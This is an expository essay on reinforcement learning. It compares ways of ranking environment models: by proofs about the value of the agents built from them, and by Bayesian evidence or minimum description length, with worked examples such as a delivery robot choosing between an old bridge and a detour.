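# Comparing environment models by what can be proved about the agents built from them

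## Environment models and the agents built from them

An environment model is a rule that predicts, for each action an agent might take, what the agent will observe next and what reward it will receive. Agents use such models to plan. A chess program plans with the rules of chess, a delivery drone with a map, and many robots with a neural network trained on recordings of earlier movements (roboticists call it a world model). Candidate models of the same environment often disagree, so someone has to choose which one the agent will use. People usually compare models by checking which one predicted recorded data better, or by running the agent built from each and counting the reward. At least in principle, one can also compare models without any trials, by proving from stated assumptions that the agent built from one performs better than the agent built from the other. Explaining what such a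 proof would be about requires a few definitions from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act for reward.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a two-player game. In each round, the agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward (a number), and both moves are added to the end of a record called the history.

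A policy is a rule that picks an action a for every possible history h:

a = π(h)

An environment fixes the other half of the exchange. Given the history and the agent's latest action, it sets the probability of each next observation o and reward r:

μ(o, r | h, a)

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) adds one condition, that an action has no effect on earlier observations and rewards. The definition is otherwise very permissive. The probabilities may depend on the whole history, so an action on the agent's first day can still affect them on its thousandth.

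An environment model has exactly the same form:

ν(o, r | h, a)

Veness and colleagues use the same definition for the real environment and the agent's model of it. The real environment μ generates what the agent sees, and the agent usually does not know μ. The agent plans with a model ν in place of μ. A mixture, which is a weighted average of many models, also meets the definition, so it can serve as ν.

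The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward it can expect over the next m steps:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ]

The E is the average over all histories that can arise when π picks the actions and μ supplies the observations and rewards, weighted by their probabilities. For runs with no fixed end, one multiplies each later reward by a further factor γ, a number below 1, which keeps the sum finite if the rewards are bounded. The second argument of V specifies which environment supplies the observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is what the policy really earns on average, while V(π, ν) is what the model ν predicts it will earn.

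### From a model to an agent

A model on its own does nothing. Some procedure has to turn it into a policy, and that procedure is the agent builder: a function B that takes a model ν and returns a policy B(ν). The builder that theorists use most is exact planning, which returns the policy with the highest predicted value:

B(ν) = the policy π for which V(π, ν) is largest

To find its next action, an exact planner lists every sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to m steps ahead, then works backwards. At the last step, it picks the best action for each possible history. One step earlier, it averages over what might be observed, using the probabilities in ν, and picks the action with the best average. It repeats this until it reaches the present. With 4 actions and 10 possible combinations of observation and reward, each step multiplies the number of futures by 40, so ten steps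 give about 10¹⁶ of them. Veness and colleagues call the amount of computation this naive method needs "unacceptable for all but tiny values of *m*". They replace it with a search that samples possible futures from the model, mostly the promising ones. Given enough time, the search's estimates converge to the exact values. If it is stopped earlier, it may choose a different action, so the same ν yields a different policy.

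A chess example in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* shows how large the difference can be. A program can in principle search the game tree to its end and select the optimal move in every position. Under tournament rules it would lose, because it would run out of time long before the search finished, even though its model, the rules of chess, has no error. A program with the same rules that stops searching after a minute and plays its best guess would do far better. Russell and Subramanian therefore distinguish the agent program from the agent function, which is what the program running on a given machine actually does at each moment, delays included. For the same reason, an agent builder has to include its time limit and its machine, because "plan with this model" does not fully specify an agent.

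A designer cares about V(B(ν), μ), the score that the agent built by B from the model ν gets in the real environment μ.

### Three standards for judging a model

We can judge an environment model by how well it fits the data recorded so far, how accurately it describes the real environment (including the parts nobody has visited yet), or how much reward an agent using it will earn. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) remark in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that from a purely utilitarian point of view, only a model's predictions matter, not the model itself. This is true, but some predictions matter more than others, because a prediction affects reward only through the actions it leads to.

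*Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) gives the everyday example of a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery destination. The drone's goal is harmless, but it still sets the pizza down in traffic. With some invented numbers, the same example can separate all three standards. Suppose the town has 100 addresses. The drone's log covers ten of them, and a position sensor error put one of those ten in the wrong place. A pizza delivered to the right address earns 1 point, a pizza at the wrong door earns 0, and a pizza on the highway loses 10. Tonight's order comes from an address that is not in the log, and the shop has three maps.

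| Map | Log entries it matches (of 10) | Addresses it has right (of 100) | Points for tonight's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a recent survey with one bad error | 9 | 99 | −10 |
| B, an old street plan | 6 | 80 | 1 |
| C, drawn from the drone's own log | 10 | 40 | 0 |

Map C fits the past best, because it reproduces even the sensor's error. Map A is the most accurate. The drone earns the most tonight with map B, because tonight's address is the only one A gets wrong. The last column also depends on where orders come from and how the drone is built. If orders came equally often from all 100 addresses, the drone would earn 89 points per hundred orders with A and 80 with B. If a more careful builder made the drone land only where its camera showed a doorstep, it would lose no points tonight with map A, instead of 10.

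*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this gap, which people who train models from data know well. Training fits the model to recorded trajectories, but a controller then uses the model to maximise a reward that played no part in the training. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes two forms this mismatch can take. An agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an accurate model is wrong, or it may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. The first is more worrying because a planner looks for whatever its model rates highest, and mistakes in the agent's favour raise that rating.

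In experiments too, models that predict better do not reliably produce better agents. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys work in which predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) compared prediction errors over 256 runs in each of four settings and found that the errors in successful and failed runs largely overlapped. Situations unlike the training data explained the failures better than the size of the error did. In the tests of *World-in-World* (2025), models that produced better-looking video did not reliably help agents finish their tasks. More computing time at the moment of decision did help, but that is an effect of the builder, not the model. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) accordingly treats the correct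 ranking of policies as a better test of a model than pixel-by-pixel accuracy.

Accuracy still matters. If ν equals μ and the builder plans exactly, the resulting policy is optimal by definition. The standards can rank models differently when the models have errors or the planner has limits, as is nearly always the case in practice.

It can also be hard to tell whether the model or the search caused a failure. *Search or Scoring* (2026) gives an example of each. It studies robot planners that sample many candidate action sequences and keep the one with the lowest predicted cost. On a door-opening task, the chosen plan had a predicted cost of 0.79 but a real cost of 1.67, and the door ended up much less open than predicted. With the same model, a different selection rule picked a plan with a higher predicted cost, 1.01, but its real cost was 0.35 and it succeeded. On another task, the model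 correctly predicted that the chosen plan would fail and that a known solution would work, but the search never sampled anything as good as that solution. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) separates the two causes by replacing the model with the real simulator, so that prediction error is zero and any remaining failure must come from elsewhere.

### When an agent's value is a theorem

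All of those results came from running agents, whereas a theorem is proved within a formal system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes a formal system as a set of axioms, the statements one may start from, together with rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A formal proof is a finite list of statements in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last statement is a theorem. Whether a statement is an axiom, and whether it follows by a rule, must be mechanically decidable, so a computer can check any proposed proof line by line without regard to what the statements mean. Rathmanner and Hutter compare this with reasoning from data, in which prior beliefs take the place of the axioms and the result is a degree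 of belief instead of a theorem.

Once someone has written down both a policy and an environment, as tables or as programs, the policy's value in that environment is a mathematical quantity that can be the subject of proofs. *TorchLean* (2026) does this in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a proof. It defines a grid world, a board on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. A move into the border leaves the agent where it is. A move onto the goal cell earns 0 and ends the run, and every other move earns −1.

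The smallest interesting board is a corridor of three cells, with the goal at the right end and the agent starting at the left. The value of a policy from a given cell is the reward for its next move plus γ times its value from the cell where it lands, with nothing added once the run has ended. In this example γ is 0.9. For the policy "always go right", the value from the middle cell is 0, because the next move reaches the goal, so the value from the left cell is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. The policy "always go left" pushes against the border forever, so its value v satisfies v = −1 + 0.9v, which gives v = −10. Both values follow from the table of moves by arithmetic, so we can prove that the right-going agent is better, since −1 is greater than −10, without running either agent.

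The same holds for agents written as programs, even ones that reason about each other. Levine describes FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it. One can prove from the same axioms that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, and researchers have since used Lean to check proofs of this kind.

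Environment models can also include time limits. Russell and Subramanian consider programs assembled from ready-made decision procedures, each with a known running time and a known average reward. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first ten seconds, a program that runs them in that order has a value of 0.25. They prove that when the deadline is fixed and known, the best program consists of the single best procedure that finishes in time. For a deadline of six seconds, that is the procedure with an average reward of 0.5.

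Such theorems are useful only to the extent that the description they start from is accurate. *TorchLean* excludes external simulators from its theorems because Lean can check that a recorded run has the right format, but not that the simulator behaves as the definitions require. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) notes that no automatic check can establish, in general, whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and that this still takes human experts. A proof can establish something about a real town or warehouse only through assumptions about μ, stated as axioms.

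In the corridor, the axioms describe the environment completely, so a designer who knows them could plan with μ itself and would rarely need to choose between models. Usually, the designer knows only some facts about the real environment, and has two candidate models and a builder that can turn either one into an agent. The designer then needs grounds for judging one model better than the other before running either agent.

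## Ranking models by what can be proved about their agents

Suppose the designer writes down a list of axioms T. It contains the definitions of two models, ν₁ and ν₂, the definition of the builder B, and whatever she is willing to assume about the real environment μ. Model ν₁ ranks above model ν₂ if there is a proof from T of the statement

V(B(ν₁), μ) > V(B(ν₂), μ)

This proved comparison means that the agent B builds from ν₁ earns more on average in the real environment than the agent B builds from ν₂. Both values have μ as their second argument, so a model's rank does not depend on how much reward it predicts for its own agent.

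In the corridor of three cells, the axioms listed every move, so μ stood for one known environment. Here T only narrows down which environment μ could be. A proof from T cannot use any fact about μ that T leaves out, so its conclusion holds in every environment that fits the axioms. Proofs are therefore hard to find, but the designer does not need to know which of those environments her agent will face.

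Nobody seems to have published the criterion in exactly this form, and it is reconstructed here from work with other aims. Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber each designed an agent that uses proofs about programs to select them. Russell and Subramanian wanted to prove that a program is the best one for its machine. Their method has four steps: specify the environment and what counts as success in it, specify a class of machines, propose a way of constructing agents, and prove that the construction yields the best agent those machines can run. Ranking two models requires proving less, since neither agent has to be the best.

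*What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a related criterion, by which an agent ranks its own actions using proofs. The agent looks for theorems of the form "if I take this action, my payoff is U" and takes the action with the highest U. The paper's example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one containing a thousand dollars. The agent can prove that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. Oddly, most of its theorems start from a false premise, since it will take only one of the actions. A designer who compares two models avoids this because V(B(ν₁), μ) and V(B(ν₂), μ) are both well-defined, even if she only ever builds one of the agents.

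### The bridge and the detour

A delivery robot can reach a customer over an old bridge or by a longer road. Crossing earns 1 point if the bridge holds and −10 if it collapses, while the detour always earns 0.5. If p is the real probability of a collapse, the value of crossing is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p

The two routes are equally good when p = 1/22, or about 0.045. The robot should cross when p is lower and take the detour when p is higher.

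The designer has two models. In model A the bridge never collapses (p = 0), and in model B it collapses half the time (p = 0.5). She uses exact planning to build an agent from each model. The agent built from A predicts 1 point for crossing, so it crosses. The agent built from B predicts −4.5 for crossing, so it takes the detour.

An engineer has inspected the bridge and found that p lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The designer accepts this finding and adds it to T as an axiom. Since p is at least 0.1, the value of crossing is at most 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, which is less than 0.5. Model B therefore ranks above model A, with an advantage of at least 0.6 points per trip, and 3.9 if p is 0.4.

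Suppose p is 0.1. Model A's estimate is off by 0.1 and model B's by 0.4, so A is more accurate but still produces the worse agent. (A measure of accuracy that penalizes false certainty would give A a worse score.) Hutter remarks in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a policy based on a closer estimate of the environment generally does better there, because it is more tailored to that environment. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the bridge is an exception because A's smaller error pushes the agent across the threshold at 1/22, while B's larger error does not.

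After a less thorough inspection, T might only imply that p is between 0.02 and 0.4. If p is 0.02, crossing is worth 0.78 and the agent built from A is better. If p is 0.4, crossing is worth −3.4 and the agent built from B is better. Both values are consistent with the axioms, so neither agent can be proved better, and the criterion does not rank the two models. One agent is almost certainly better than the other, but the designer cannot tell which. By contrast, a model with p = 0.3 ties with model B, because the builder turns both into the same detouring agent.

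### The case for ranking by proof

The criterion is attractive mainly because it measures what the designer wants from a model. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent with limited capacity should devote it to a model that is directly useful for planning rather than to predicting every change in its surroundings. Likewise, the proof about the bridge concerns points earned from deliveries, not the accuracy of either model.

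Ranking models by proof also avoids having to send a robot over the bridge. Suppose again that p is 0.1, and the designer tests the crossing agent on ten trips, repairing the bridge after every collapse. There is a 65% chance of at least one collapse during the test. In the other 35% of cases, the bridge holds every time, the crossing agent scores 10 points against 5 for the detouring agent, and the designer picks the wrong model. A longer test would make this mistake less likely, but only by causing more collapses.

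A proof also shows where an error could be. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a plan for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, makes this argument by citing cryptography as a precedent. A proof does not bring complete confidence, but it leaves only the assumptions in doubt, which is better than relying on a series of rough steps that may each contain a mistake or a hidden assumption. It adds that a provably secure protocol will not protect people who choose their birthday as a password. If the engineer was wrong and p is really 0.01, the robot loses 0.39 points on every trip by avoiding a bridge it should have crossed. The proof about the bridge is still valid, so the designer would at least know which axiom to recheck.

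I find the argument from risk the more convincing one, at least for environments where a failed trial is expensive.

 Where trials are cheap and harmless, a designer can simply run both agents.

### Why the builder has to be fixed

The ranking of A and B depends on the builder. With a cautious builder that adds 0.1 to every probability of collapse, both agents would take the detour and the models would tie. With a perverse builder that picks the action with the lowest predicted value, the agent built from A would take the detour and the agent built from B would cross, so A would rank above B.

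One might try to remove this dependence by pairing each model with the builder that suits it best. The score of a model would then be

S(ν) = the largest V(B(ν), μ) over all builders B

This fails because a builder may ignore its input. For every policy π, there is a builder that returns π whatever model it receives. The largest value over all builders is therefore the largest value over all policies, which does not depend on ν. Every model gets the same score, so an inaccurate model ranks as high as a perfect one.

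Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, uses a similar trick to prove a lemma that for any agent and any one deterministic environment, a second agent can earn exactly the same total reward while ignoring all observations and rewards. The second agent simply replays the actions the first agent took in that environment. A high score in one known environment is therefore no evidence that an agent used its model.

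This argument has a limit. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. If a versatile agent ignores the model ν that its designer supplied, its knowledge of the environment must have come in another way, which in the example above was through the builder.

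The simplest remedy is to choose one builder for all the models before looking at them. Alternatively, the designer can let the builder vary but keep it too small to contain a good policy. If each step has ten possible results, a table of what to do at every point in a 20-step run needs about 10¹⁹ entries. No drone could store that, whereas a planning program fits on a few pages. If the builder is limited to a few pages, most of the agent's information about the town has to come from its map. Limiting running time would not be enough, because looking up an action in a table is quick.

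Russell and Subramanian supply the notation for agents with limited resources. V(l, M, E) is the value of program l when machine M runs it in environment E, taking into account the time the program spends computing. An agent is perfectly rational if no behaviour would have a higher value, even behaviour that no program could produce on M. It is bounded-optimal if no other program for M would have a higher value. Their example is a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits. The number of programs that fit in it has about 20 million digits but is finite, so at least one of them must have the best expected tournament results, though they do not claim to know which.

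To compare models in this notation, let l₁ and l₂ be programs that contain the same planner, with model ν₁ in l₁ and model ν₂ in l₂. The statement to prove is V(l₁, M, μ) > V(l₂, M, μ). A model's rank now depends on its size and speed as well as its predictions, so a crude model that leaves time for planning can rank above an accurate one that does not.

One of their lemmas gives comparisons of this kind directly. It applies to machines such as an automated mail sorter, which must route each letter before the next one arrives. If, after t seconds, the best action program 1 has found has at least as high an expected reward as the best action program 2 has found, and this holds for every t, then program 1's value is at least as high as program 2's, whatever the probabilities of the different arrival times.

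Suppose that planning with ν₁ finds an action worth 0.2 after 2 seconds and one worth 0.6 after 5, while planning with ν₂ finds an action worth 0.2 after 3 seconds and one worth 0.5 after 6. At every moment, the best action found with ν₁ is worth at least as much as the best found with ν₂, so the designer can prove that the agent built from ν₁ is at least as good without knowing when letters arrive. To prove that it is strictly better, she needs a further axiom, for example that the next letter sometimes arrives between 5 and 6 seconds. If planning with ν₂ found its first action after 1 second instead of 3, the lemma would no longer apply, because ν₂ would have the better action whenever a letter arrived between 1 and 2 seconds. The agent starts over with each letter, and all letters are drawn from the same distribution, so a comparison proved for one letter holds for the whole day's mail.

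### Why the axioms have to describe the environment

Even the lemma about the mail sorter requires knowing how good each action is in the environment. The definitions of the models and the builder are never enough by themselves to prove one agent better than another. The reason is a construction in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015).

If two policies, π₁ and π₂, at some point act differently after the same history, there is an environment in which π₁ does better. This environment reproduces the history up to the first point where they differ. If the next action is the one π₁ picks, the reward is 1 at every later step, and otherwise it is 0 forever. The policies receive the same rewards before they differ, so π₁ has the higher return. With γ = 0.9 and a difference at the first step, π₁ has a return of 10 and π₂ has a return of 0. If they first differ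 at the tenth step, the gap in return is still about 3.9. Rewarding the action of π₂ instead reverses the order.

Each of these environments consists of a short script and a switch, and a finite-state machine can run it. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter use these simple environments to prove that if the class includes all the computable ones, every policy meets this well-known standard, even one that never does anything useful.

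A comparison can therefore be proved only if T excludes every environment in which the other agent does as well or better. In the bridge example, the axiom that p is at least 0.1 and the payoffs together exclude these environments. The definitions of models A and B allow a town where somebody gives 20 points to anyone who crosses the bridge. The designer rules it out by specifying that a safe crossing earns 1 point.

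Such environments can cancel out completely. Hibbard (2008) proves this in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* for a large class of environments, those that are deterministic, have finitely many states, and never return to a state they have left. If all environments in this class with the same number of states get the same weight, every agent has the same average value, which is the average of the possible rewards.

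The smallest case has one choice, between crossing and the detour, with a reward of 0 or 1 for each. There are four such environments: both routes earn 1, neither does, only crossing does, or only the detour does. Crossing earns 1 in two of the four, and so does the detour. For longer runs, Hibbard pairs up environments that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that state. Because states never recur, it can reach that state only once, so it cannot learn from experience which reward it will get. In this class, past behaviour carries no information about future behaviour. Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the condition that states never recur, because of the second law of thermodynamics.

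Unequal weights would break the tie. Russell and Subramanian define an agent's value over a set of environments as an average weighted by the probability of each. If T contains such probabilities, every agent gets a single number and any two agents can be compared, but the ranking depends on the weights. A common proposal gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can generate, and program length depends on the programming language. Hibbard shows that for any environment, some language gives it a weight of one half and makes the total weight of all the others as small as one likes, so the ranking depends almost entirely on that environment. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", and any margin, some weighting of this type puts the policy's score within that margin of the highest possible. A set of weights is therefore a strong assumption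 about the environment, and the designer needs to justify it as much as any other axiom.

Alexander tries to avoid numerical weights by letting environments vote on which of two agents is better. If there are finitely many environments, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that the only rule satisfying two modest conditions is one in which a single environment decides everything. With infinitely many environments, there are other rules, and they rank every pair of agents. However, each depends on a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that provably exists but that nobody can construct explicitly, so these rules are little help to a designer comparing two particular models.

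So "without testing" can only mean without new trials of the two agents. We still need information about the environment, from sources such as measurements of rust, records of similar bridges or the laws of mechanics. In the bridge example, the proof is two lines of arithmetic, and most of the effort went into the inspection.

### An order with gaps

If the axioms are consistent, proved comparisons form what mathematicians call a strict partial order. No model ranks above itself, and a proof that ν₁ beats ν₂ combines with a proof that ν₂ beats ν₃ into a proof that ν₁ beats ν₃. Some pairs remain unranked, as A and B do when p may be as low as 0.02. (From inconsistent axioms one can prove anything, including that each of two models beats the other.)

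Decision theorists have studied nearly the same order under the name maximality. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers people who know a range for a probability but not its exact value. Under maximality, they prefer one option to another only if its expected gain is higher for every probability in the range. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains the rule with two people who choose different options. The one with the preferred option can expect to gain more even if all the uncertainty resolves in the other's favour. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces the idea to Robert Aumann in 1962 and names Peter Walley as its main advocate. When the range shrinks to a single probability, every pair of options can be ranked and the rule becomes ordinary maximisation of expected gain.

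Proved comparisons work like maximality, with the environments that fit T in place of the probabilities in the range, and the value of the agent in place of the expected gain. However, maximality only requires the inequality to hold throughout the range, while a proved comparison also requires a proof, and some true statements have no proof.

The gaps can be frustrating. Suppose T places p between 0.04 and 0.4. If p is 0.04, crossing is better by 0.06 points, and if p is 0.4, it is worse by 3.9. Most people would take the detour, but it can't be proved better because crossing wins in a tiny part of the range. Hutter makes the general point in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few. Applying this requires deciding how much each environment counts, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

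The designer can also adjust the criterion itself. If p may be exactly 1/22 but no lower, the detour is never worse and the strict inequality fails only at that one point, so she might accept "at least as good" in place of "better". If switching models is expensive, she might instead require a margin δ:

V(B(ν₁), μ) > V(B(ν₂), μ) + δ

When p lies between 0.1 and 0.4, model B passes this stricter test for any δ below 0.6.

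### Proved comparisons and comparisons of guarantees

Proving something about each agent separately is often easier than proving that one beats the other. Suppose the designer has proved that agent 1 earns at least 3 and that agent 2 earns at least 5. A comparison of guarantees ranks agents by the highest lower bound proved for each, so it puts agent 2 first. But if the real values are 8 and 6, this ranking is wrong even though both proofs are correct, because the bound for agent 1 is further below its real value. A better mathematician might be able to raise that bound, but no valid proof can if T leaves open an environment in which agent 1 earns only 3.

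Separate bounds do yield a proved comparison if the lower bound for one agent is above the upper bound for the other. Troffaes calls this interval dominance. It is a safe test but a weak one, as his example of a coin shows. The probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%, and there are six bets:

| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
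| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Bets 1 and 6 have almost the same range of expected gains, so bounding each gain separately cannot rank them, but bounding the difference can. Compared with bet 6, bet 1 gains 0.1 less on heads and 0.3 more on tails, so it is better whenever the probability of heads is below 75%, which is true across the whole range of possible probabilities. Uncertainty about the coin affects both bets in nearly the same way, so most of it cancels when we subtract one gain from the other. The same can happen with two agents in one town, where traffic and weather may be uncertain but affect both agents alike.

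Bet 5 has the best guarantee, 2.35, but it isn't the best bet for any probability in the range. Bet 3 beats it if the probability of heads is above 35%, and bet 2 beats it if that probability is below about 41%. A person who chooses by guarantees therefore picks a bet that anyone who knew the real probability would reject. That may still be reasonable for someone who mainly wants to avoid a bad result.

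Comparing models in pairs takes more work. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* judges maximality better founded and more useful than interval dominance, but notes that it requires n² − n calculations for n options, while separate bounds require 2n. For 100 models, that is 9,900 calculations instead of 200. A designer can save some of this work by first discarding every model that loses on separate bounds, then comparing the rest in pairs.

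Comparing guarantees is practical because it nearly always gives an answer. If the designer knows only that p is between 0.02 and 0.4, there is no proved comparison between A and B, but the guarantees are −3.4 for crossing and 0.5 for the detour, so the designer would choose model B. The ranking can flip, however, if the designer learns more. If a second inspection shows that p is at most 0.03, the guarantee for crossing rises to 0.67 and A ranks first. A proved comparison cannot flip as long as the axioms stay consistent, because the old proofs remain valid when the designer adds axioms. A ranking by guarantee can change even without new facts. If somebody found a better proof, showing that agent 1 earns at least 7, agent 1 would move ahead of agent 2.

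## Ranking models by probability or description length

Most people who compare models prefer the one that assigns the recorded data a higher probability, or the one that lets them encode the data in fewer bits, without proving anything about an agent. Both methods work without specifying the agent's purpose, and they nearly always produce a ranking, even for pairs of models that no proof can rank.

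### Scoring a model by its predictions

Bayesian model selection starts from a prior, the probability P(ν) that each candidate model has before anyone looks at the data. The data D is a history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment model does not predict the agent's actions, so its score is the product of the probabilities it gave to each observation and reward, given everything that came before:

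P(D | ν) = ν(o₁, r₁ | a₁) × ν(o₂, r₂ | h₁, a₂) × …

Bayes' formula combines this score with the prior to give the posterior, the model's probability in the light of the data:

P(ν | D) = P(ν) × P(D | ν) / P(D)

P(D) is the same for every model, so it drops out when we compare two of them:

P(ν₁ | D) / P(ν₂ | D) = [P(ν₁) / P(ν₂)] × [P(D | ν₁) / P(D | ν₂)]

The last ratio is the Bayes factor. In *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity*, Gao, Li and Vitányi observe that Bayes' formula only restates the definition of conditional probability. The bitter dispute over it concerns the prior, which the formula does not supply. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) notes that if all models have the same prior, the one with the highest P(D | ν) also has the highest posterior.

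Some models contain an adjustable number, such as an unknown probability p that a bridge collapses. Their score is an average over the possible values of p, weighted by a prior over p:

P(D | ν) = ∫ P(D | ν, p) P(p | ν) dp

Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood, or the evidence for the model. A model in which every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely gives ten safe crossings in a row a probability of 1/11, the average of (1 − p)¹⁰ over that range. A model that fixes p at 0 gives the same ten crossings a probability of 1. The flexible model scores lower because it also assigns probability to sequences that include a collapse.

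### Counting bits

*Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*, a paper by Jorma Rissanen from 1978, introduced the principle of minimum description length (MDL), according to the overview *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019). In its simplest form, the best model is the one with the smallest total

L(ν) + L(D | ν)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to write down the data using the model. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more probable events, so an event of probability q takes about log₂(1/q) bits. The second term is therefore log₂(1/P(D | ν)). If the model gives the data a probability of 1/1024, encoding the data takes 10 bits.

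Suppose now that a Bayesian gives each model the prior

P(ν) = 2^(−L(ν))

These priors add up to at most 1 as long as no model's codeword is the beginning of another's. The posterior is then proportional to

2^(−L(ν)) × P(D | ν) = 2^(−[L(ν) + L(D | ν)])

The model with the shortest total description is also the most probable, and each bit removed from its description doubles its probability relative to the others.

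Gao and colleagues illustrate the trade-off by fitting curves to points. Suppose there are 20 points, and each coefficient of a curve takes 10 bits. A horizontal line has one coefficient and might leave errors that take 90 bits to record, for a total of 100 bits. A sloping line might take 20 bits for its coefficients and 40 for its errors, or 60 in total, and a parabola might take 30 and 35, or 65 in total. A curve of degree 19 can pass through every point, but its 20 coefficients take 200 bits. MDL selects the sloping line because it has the smallest total.

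The same paper tried the method on two learning problems. In one, a program learned to recognise a person's handwriting, and the designers had to choose how densely to sample points along each pen stroke. In the other, a small neural network learned to predict the position of a two-jointed robot arm's tip from its joint angles, and they had to choose the number of nodes in its middle layer. In both cases, the setting with the shortest description also did best on new examples. In *Parsimonious Inference*, Duersch and Catanach (2021) fitted polynomials of degree 20 to only 12 points without penalising complexity. The curves bent to follow individual data points, even when 1,000 extra points were used to decide when to stop training. A method that penalised description length found much simpler curves.

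The first term, L(ν), depends on how we encode the hypotheses. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the method as replacing an unknown prior, which depends on the phenomenon, with a fixed one that depends on this encoding. In the ideal version, L(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity K(ν), the length of the shortest program that generates the model. No general method can compute K, so practitioners substitute a code they can compute. The exact match with Bayesian selection holds only for the simplest, two-part form of MDL. Later versions use other codes, and *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that the Bayesian code has no special status among them.

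### The case for ranking by data

Ranking by proof requires a reward function, a fixed builder, a list of axioms and a successful search for a proof, whereas ranking by data requires only the data and the models. After each observation, one multiplies each model's score by the probability the model assigned to that observation. For models with many parameters, the averages over parameter values can be hard to compute, as *Model Selection Techniques* notes, but there are standard approximations.

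A model chosen this way can also be reused when the goal changes. After ten safe crossings, the model that started with every p equally likely gives a collapse a probability of 1/12. Suppose the shop then buys padded boxes, so that a collapse costs 1 point instead of 10. Crossing is now worth 1 − 2p, which is 0.83 under the same model, compared with 0.5 for the detour, so the robot crosses. The designer who ranks by proof has to start over, and this time she can't prove that either route is better, because with p between 0.1 and 0.4, crossing could be worth anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

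Another argument for using probability is consistency. Duersch and Catanach cite Richard Cox's 1946 result that any system of degrees of belief that agrees with ordinary logic must obey the laws of probability and revise beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Rathmanner and Hutter build on the same foundation and argue that optimal intelligence may be just optimal prediction combined with optimal decision-making, in which case one solution to the prediction problem could serve every purpose.

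I think this is a strong argument about how to update a whole set of beliefs, but it doesn't justify selecting the most probable model and discarding the rest. Duersch and Catanach reject that further step, holding that inference should keep many explanations, each according to its plausibility.

### Agents that bet

For one kind of agent, the ranking by data is already a ranking by performance. Suppose a market sells tickets that pay 1 if a bridge holds tomorrow, at a price of 0.7. Agent 1 has a model that gives this a probability of 0.8, and agent 2's model gives it 0.6. Both follow the Kelly strategy, which makes the expected logarithm of their wealth as large as possible. By the formula in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), agent 1 should stake

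(0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 1/3

of its wealth on the bridge holding. If the bridge holds, the agent's wealth grows by a factor of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. If it collapses, the factor is 0.2/0.3, because the agent has lost a third of its money. Agent 2 thinks the tickets are too expensive and stakes a seventh of its wealth on a collapse. Its factors are 0.6/0.7 and 0.4/0.3.

In each case, an agent's wealth changes by the probability its model gave to the outcome, divided by the market's probability. When we divide agent 1's factor by agent 2's, the market's probability cancels. What remains is 0.8/0.6 if the bridge holds and 0.2/0.4 if it collapses, the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Over many rounds these ratios multiply, so if both agents start with the same amount,

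wealth of agent 1 / wealth of agent 2 = P(D | ν₁) / P(D | ν₂)

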